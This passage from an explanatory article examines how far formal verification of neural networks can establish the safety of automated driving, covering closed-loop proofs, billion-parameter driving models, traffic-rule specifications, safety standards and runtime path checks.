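| Scene | Edges in the scene | Distance to target | Computing time | Directions ruled out |
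|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple test scene | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 minutes | 24 of 36 |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | 48 minutes | 23 of 36 |
| Warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | 36 hours | 81 of 654 |
| London street | 68,400 | 10.5 m | 82 hours | 0 of 1,209 |

The scene with buildings shows the improvement over the earlier method, which had not finished dividing the first region after more than nine hours.

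The London result is less impressive than its size suggests. The verifier could not rule out any of the three directions (left, straight or right) for any of the 403 interval images, yet the method found no collision. Every possible sequence of directions was therefore safe over those 10.5 metres, and the proof would hold for any network that chose among them, even at random. In the simple test scene, the verifier ruled out two of every three directions, so that proof does depend on what the network learned.

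The distances are also short, and the starting regions are tiny. In the scene with buildings, the region was a cube with one-centimetre sides. When the target was moved to 25.5 metres, the method produced no verdict in any of five scenes within 20 hours.

The camera always points in the same direction and nothing in the scene moves, so the method does not yet suit a car, which has to turn and share the road. The scenes are also artificial, which Habeeb and colleagues defend by citing tests in which 93.3 per cent of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track. That is encouraging for a simulator, but about one in 15 of those runs was unsafe on the track, and nobody could have identified which ones from a proof about the simulated scene.

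Newer work covers more general camera movements. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Kouvaros and colleagues derive a formula that links the camera's position and orientation to the value of each pixel, and use it to verify vision networks when the camera moves in three dimensions. A homography describes how the picture of a flat surface changes as the camera moves, so it works well for lane markings on a level road but not for pedestrians and other cars, which are not flat.

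## The case that highly automated driving functions remain unverified

None of the networks in these studies is known to have driven passengers on public roads. People who say that highly automated driving remains unverified can therefore accept all of these proofs, because they claim that no proof covers the learned functions of a Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle in the traffic, weather and light in which it drives. The strength of this claim depends on the size of the networks, the properties researchers prove, how much of the vehicle and its surroundings a proof includes, and whether anything short of proof should count.

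Researchers in the field mostly agree that much work remains. Ladner and colleagues, who ran the 2026 competition, call neural-network verification an open problem. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, who verified the four steering networks in CARLA, write in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that formal verification of end-to-end driving under realistic disturbances remains largely unexplored. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, also list learned components as an unsolved problem. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because they treat the car's components as black boxes and do not try to verify a network.

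### Networks with billions of parameters

Tesla released version 15 of FSD, its driving software, in the United States on 22 November 2026. Its network has about 10 billion parameters, up from about 1 billion, according to Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, cited in the Chinese news report *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (网通社, 2026). In April, Elon Musk had announced a roughly tenfold increase, Teslarati reported. Tesla's robotaxis run the same software.

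The chip maker NVIDIA publishes driving models that other companies can adapt. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the parts of one of them, Alpamayo-R1, which total about 11 billion parameters. Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion, according to NVIDIA. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, does not disclose the size of the networks in its cars. Waymo (2025) compared research models for motion prediction with about 1 million and 30 million parameters and found that the larger one covered the possible futures more realistically.

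| Network | Parameters | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | Training smaller driving models |
| Alpamayo-R1 | About 11 billion | Published driving model |
| Tesla FSD v15 | About 10 billion | Customers' cars and robotaxis |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Verification benchmark |
| Object detectors (YOLO) | 22,000 to 37 million | Verification benchmark |
| Waymo's motion predictors | About 1 million and 30 million | Research |
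| Vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | Verification benchmark |

Tesla's network has about 72 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 130,000 times as many as the largest benchmark transformer. These ratios are only a rough guide to difficulty, because parameters are constants during verification and a verifier can sometimes handle a very large network if the input set is tiny, for example when only one pixel of a VGG-16 input image can change. The structure of the newer models is a more serious obstacle than their size.

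### How a model of this kind produces a path

Alpamayo-R1 works in stages. A vision transformer with 27 layers turns the camera images into lists of features. A language model with 36 layers reads these features and writes a short text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Another network with 36 layers, the action decoder, then produces a path of 64 points. It starts from random numbers and turns them into a path in ten steps:

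aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + v(aₖ, k/10, c)/10.

Here aₖ is the unfinished path after k steps, c is the language model's internal representation of the scene, and v is the correction that the decoder computes.

Every stage contains attention, which is so hard to verify that the α,β-CROWN team limited the transformers in its benchmark to two or three layers. Generating text adds a different difficulty because the model picks each token from a list and feeds it back in before picking the next. A slight change in the image can therefore switch one token and alter everything after it. If two tokens were possible at each of 20 positions, the verifier would have to account for more than a million texts.

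The decoder then runs ten times, so the bounds must pass through 360 layers. Each step starts from the result of the last one, and errors in the bounds therefore accumulate as they do in closed-loop reachability analysis. If the intervals grew by half at each step, they would be 58 times as wide at the end.

Because of the random numbers, the same images can lead to different paths, so an engineer has to decide whether a property must hold for every possible draw. Models of this type usually draw from a normal distribution, and no bounded input set contains every possible draw from it. The engineer could fix the random numbers in advance, or exclude extreme draws and accept a small probability of failure.

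Burgio and colleagues write that learned components do not fit traditional formal methods because their behaviour is non-deterministic. This is true of a model that samples the text and path it outputs, but not of the ReLU controllers in most verification studies, which, once trained, give the same output for the same input, apart from rounding.

### Verifying a smaller copy

A developer needs to verify only the model that runs in the car, not the larger teacher model used to train it. NVIDIA recommends Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher from which developers can distil compact models for the car. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo also trains smaller student models to reproduce the behaviour of its teacher models, because the teachers are too big to run on vehicles.

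Distillation can make some networks verifiable, as the steering study showed. But the distilled networks in that study used one camera and controlled only the steering of a car moving at a constant 20 mph. Waymo designs its onboard models to mirror the structure of its large model, so distillation reduces the number of parameters but probably leaves the operations that are hard to verify. The Tesla software already running in cars has 10 billion parameters.

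*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes a general conflict in which the growth in complexity that made learned robots useful also seems to limit how much confidence engineers can have in them. A developer could give up some performance for a network small enough to verify, but would then have to show that the simpler network doesn't cause more accidents than the proof prevents.

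A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so each new version of a network needs a new proof. Waymo retrains its driving models on problems it finds in recorded drives, and Tesla releases several updates a year. Repeating a proof is a minor burden if the computation takes a few minutes, as it did for the steering networks, but some of the closed-loop analyses took days.

### No formula for a pedestrian

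The most natural safety property for a perception network is that it detects every pedestrian. To verify this, engineers would have to define the input set with a formula that picks out every image containing a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and faster verifiers would not provide one. Engineers train networks on examples for this reason; if they had the formula, they could put it in the car and would not need a perception network.

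Researchers with quite different approaches agree on this point. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) name two main obstacles to verifying vision networks: modelling what the camera records and stating what the network should do. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers express safety requirements in terms of objects, distances and time, while a network receives pixels. Ghalan and colleagues think verification is limited more by how the disturbance is described than by the solver's mathematics.

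Enlarging the input sets from local robustness benchmarks does not make them suitable for checking a pedestrian detector against changes such as nightfall. Suppose nightfall darkens some pixels by as much as 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. An input set that allows every pixel to change by up to 0.6 contains the night image, but also images in which the pedestrian is indistinguishable from the background. The correct answer then differs across the set, so even a perfect detector would fail a check that requires the same answer for every image.

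To define the set of images a proof covers, researchers have used blended images, image generators and simple three-dimensional scenes. Each gives the verifier a precise set, but whether real camera images belong to that set remains an empirical question. Proofs about braking also depend on a model of the physical world, but that model needs only a few constants, which engineers can measure on a test track. Nobody has a comparable model of everything that can appear in front of a car in a city.

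### Traffic rules as properties

Properties are easier to state for planning. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to translate traffic law into temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, researchers have translated German rules on following distance and overtaking, and later translated rules on right of way at intersections.

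Signal temporal logic also handles measured quantities. If d is the distance to the car ahead and d_safe the distance the law requires, then

□[0,10] (d − d_safe ≥ 0)

means that the distance is sufficient at every moment of the next ten seconds. The logic also assigns the drive a score, which for this rule is the smallest value that d − d_safe reaches. If the margin falls from 12 metres to 3 and then recovers, the score is 3. A negative score means that the car broke the rule.

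Such formulas need exact numbers, but a law may require only a "sufficient" distance, so somebody has to choose the number. Rules can also conflict. A car may have to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle, and a verifier that checked the rule "never cross a solid line" would count this as a violation. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank the rules so that avoiding a collision comes before staying in the lane. The engineer must still define when a collision is near enough to justify breaking the lower-ranked rule.

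The formulas also apply only after something has measured d and recognised the line, so they suit a planner that receives a list of objects. For an end-to-end network, the engineer first has to connect the formulas to pixels, which again requires the missing definition of a pedestrian.

Developers differ in how much of this connection they make explicit. Waymo's model outputs a list of objects, their attributes and a description of the road, but its components also exchange embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers without a fixed meaning. A proof about how the later part of the model responds to the listed objects would therefore have to cover every embedding that could accompany them.

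Tesla replaced its modular software with an end-to-end network, and Wayve, a British developer, trains a single transformer-based model for the whole driving task. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's Elluswamy explaining that modules were easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". So part of the reason for choosing such a network is that engineers could not write down everything it should do, but a proof would require them to write down at least some of it.

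Zheng and colleagues propose to reverse this trend. In their design, large learned models help build an explicit description of the scene, with measures of uncertainty and the option of reporting "unknown", but do not control the vehicle directly. Engineers could then formally verify the parts that use this description, and many properties would be much easier to state. However, the proposal is a research agenda, and companies that have already moved to end-to-end networks would have to change how they build them. Zheng and colleagues also accept that perception errors will carry over into the description.

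### Other road users and several sensors

The closed-loop proofs about following traffic involve one car ahead in the same lane, and the proofs that start from camera images mostly concern scenes where nothing else moves. At a city junction, an automated car may face ten other road users. If each of them had three options at each of five moments, there would be 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, combinations. A verifier can cover many of them at once by bounding where each road user could be, but these bounds become wide within seconds.

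The input set is harder to define when a vehicle has several sensors. A pedestrian 20 metres away should appear at 20 metres in the camera images, the lidar data and the radar data. If a proof lets each sensor vary separately, it also covers cases in which the camera records a person and the lidar records an empty road. A fault could cause some of these cases, but most could not happen, and the impossible ones may produce counterexamples that are useless to the engineer. Successive images must also be consistent with one another. In NVIDIA's simulation setup, Alpamayo 2 Super receives four images from each of four cameras, so all 16 images have to agree.

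In the test vehicle that Burgio and colleagues describe, a converted Citroën Méhari, the system extends well beyond a single neural network. Cameras inside the car monitor the driver, and others film the road. In a test district of Modena, cameras on poles detect pedestrians, predict their movements and send the results to the car over the mobile network. If the driver becomes drowsy, the car is meant to take over and perform a safe manoeuvre. A proof about the network that detects drowsiness would not establish that the car behaves safely when a message from one of the poles is delayed.

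Burgio and colleagues ask how engineers can calculate the accuracy of such a chain from the accuracy of its parts. Suppose three modules are each correct 99 per cent of the time. The chain is correct 99 per cent of the time if the modules always fail together, and 97 per cent if no two ever fail together. The usual shortcut of multiplying the three figures is valid only if the modules fail independently, but heavy rain can affect all the cameras at once.

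Another practical problem is that verification requires the trained weights, and carmakers often buy components from suppliers that do not disclose them. The supplier or an outside assessor who receives the weights can verify the network. A carmaker that has only a sealed control unit can test it but can't prove anything about the network.

Proofs about the network's function do not cover how long it takes to run, so even a correct output may come too late. Burgio and colleagues list assigning software to the car's processors as a separate challenge, because the timing depends on it. In Alpamayo-R1, generating the text takes 78.5 per cent of the computing time. A car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres in half a second, so a path that was safe when the cameras took their pictures may be unsafe by the time it is ready.

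These difficulties also affect autonomous systems other than cars. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap by an IEEE working group, describes problems for existing verification practice wherever a system makes its own decisions in complex surroundings.

### Verifying the parts separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a standard way to verify systems that are too big to verify whole. Engineers state what each component needs from the others and what it provides in return. For example, one proof might show that a perception system's distance estimate is wrong by at most 2 metres whenever visibility exceeds 100 metres. If a second proof shows that the controller keeps a safe distance despite any error of up to 2 metres, the two components together are safe in those conditions.

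Current tools can often prove the controller's half, because the controller has few inputs and the perception error only makes its input set slightly larger. The perception system's half has the specification problem, because no formula defines the set of "every image with more than 100 metres of visibility" either. Engineers instead measure the error on recorded or simulated drives. Burgio and colleagues acknowledge that accurate assumptions are hard to guarantee and suggest monitoring them while the car drives.

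Peper and colleagues try to measure how well such an assumption holds in a new place. They divide the system's possible states into cells and record how often the perception network reports each cell when the system is really in another. From these counts they calculate a range for each probability. A model checker then finds the worst case within these ranges, which gives a lower limit on the probability that the system stays safe, for instance 99 per cent. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the network's error rates there fall within the same ranges.

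The final guarantee has two levels, for example that the system is safe with a probability of at least 99 per cent, and that this figure applies to the new environment with a probability of 60 per cent. Reporting both is more honest than reporting a single figure without saying that it assumes the old conditions. The researchers tested the method on an artificial waypoint-following task and on "mountain car", a simple control problem in which a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, so it has not yet been tested on anything like a road with traffic.

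### What developers rely on instead

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to Ghalan and colleagues, the evidence in this industry comes mostly from repeated testing and repair. After training and testing a new version of its automated driver in simulation, Waymo releases it once it has used its safety framework to confirm the "absence of unreasonable risk".

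Waymo describes its aim as AI "where safety is proven, not just promised". It largely means proof from its driving record. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. They had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, depending on the severity of the crashes counted.

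Tesla also relies on distance driven. In January, Musk said the company needed data from 10 billion miles before it could safely deploy unsupervised driving (Electrek, 2026). In April, he said Tesla would release unsupervised driving to customers gradually, as it confirmed that each area was safe. By the second quarter of 2026, robotaxis with an early form of version 15 had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision or a major accident, according to 网通社. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, that record rules out only rates above about one major accident per 127,000 miles, with 95 per cent confidence.

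Fatal accidents are so rare that even Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to provide much evidence about them. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. A developer would have to drive about 6.62 billion kilometres to show an improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Human drivers would average ten fatal accidents over that distance and would have four or fewer by chance about 3 per cent of the time, so an automated car with four or fewer would pass. Waymo's 170 million miles (274 million kilometres) are strong evidence about common crashes, but human drivers on that motorway would also most likely have covered that distance without a fatal accident.

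People often cite these figures to argue for formal verification, since testing alone would take so long. But the existing proofs cannot replace that testing. For example, a proof that fog never changes the average steering by more than a set amount does not give an accident rate. A good safety case could use both proofs and testing, because a low accident rate does not show what the network would do in an unusual situation.

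Whether the road record counts as verification depends partly on the definition, and under the strict definition of neural-network verification it does not. People who care mainly about whether the cars are safe may reasonably find 170 million miles of driving more convincing than a proof about a 52 × 52 pixel image.

### Standards and approval

Several safety standards are relevant to learned driving functions. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and assigns requirements to components whose failures engineers can list. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, as when low sun makes a working camera miss a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses AI components, and UL 4600 addresses autonomous products as a whole. Ghalan and colleagues see the same difficulty in all four, because the best end-to-end networks are the least suited to the kind of listing the standards assume.

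UL 4600 requires a safety case but leaves the choice of methods and evidence largely to the developer, who can include a formal proof but does not have to. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation and on tests on tracks and public roads, so a manufacturer can obtain approval without proving anything about a network's weights.

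Developers therefore face limited outside pressure to verify their networks, and Ghalan and colleagues write that the car industry has barely begun to adopt the method. Their assessment describes published practice, but companies keep much of their safety engineering private, and one may have verified a small controller or part of a perception network without announcing it. A company would be less likely to keep a proof covering a whole driving function secret, because it would help in dealings with regulators and customers.

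### Checking each path during driving

A separate program can also guard against a network's errors by checking each planned path before the car follows it. The program calculates where the car and other road users could be over the next few seconds and rejects the path if they might collide. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) cites work on such checks by Matthias Althoff, John Dolan and others from 2010 onwards, and a 2020 method by Christian Pek and colleagues that plans a new path if the current one is unsafe.

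The calculation uses a model of the vehicle's motion,

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), u(t)) · Δt,

where x contains the position, heading and speeds, u contains the acceleration and steering angle, and f describes how the vehicle responds. Since the sensors are imprecise and nobody knows what other drivers will do, each quantity is a range. The program repeats the step to find the area that each vehicle could occupy at each moment. The path passes if the car's own area never overlaps with another.

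This calculation does not use the driving network, so the check works equally well for a ReLU controller and a transformer with 10 billion parameters, and it does not matter whether the network's activation function suits a verifier. The check covers the path the car is about to take in the traffic around it, which may do more for passenger safety than a proof about the network.

One drawback is that the program can be too cautious. Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s and could brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². After one second, it will be between 16 and 21.5 metres further along. After three seconds, the range is 25 to 73.5 metres, and if the car might also change lanes, nearly 50 metres of both lanes are unavailable. In dense traffic, the program may find no acceptable path. Engineers can narrow the ranges by assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules, but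 the guarantee then fails if a driver breaks them.

The check also depends on perception. If the network misses a pedestrian, the program calculates no area for that person and can approve a path through them. This gap is serious because verifiers have the most trouble with perception. Some designers widen the ranges to allow for measurement errors, which helps when a pedestrian's measured position is slightly wrong but not when the network fails to detect the pedestrian.

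The car needs something safe to do after it rejects a path. In the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues recommend, a monitor checks the learned controller and hands over to a simpler, verified controller when the learned one is about to act unsafely. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor intervenes in time and that the simple controller is safe from that point on. The car-following study with KeYmaera X used a monitor of this general kind.

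Waymo uses a separate layer on the vehicle that, according to a company post, "verifies the trajectories" from its learned model. The company does not explain in the post how the layer decides or whether its decisions come with a proof. Any such proof would cover only a single trajectory and would leave the model that produced it unverified.

Each check must finish quickly. Fan and colleagues consider exact reachability calculations too slow for complex traffic and approximate ones too conservative, so they trained a transformer-based network to predict the reachable areas. This made the check faster in several simulated scenarios. But a trained network can underestimate an area, and the program would then approve an unsafe path. To restore the original guarantee, someone would have to prove that this second network never underestimates an area.
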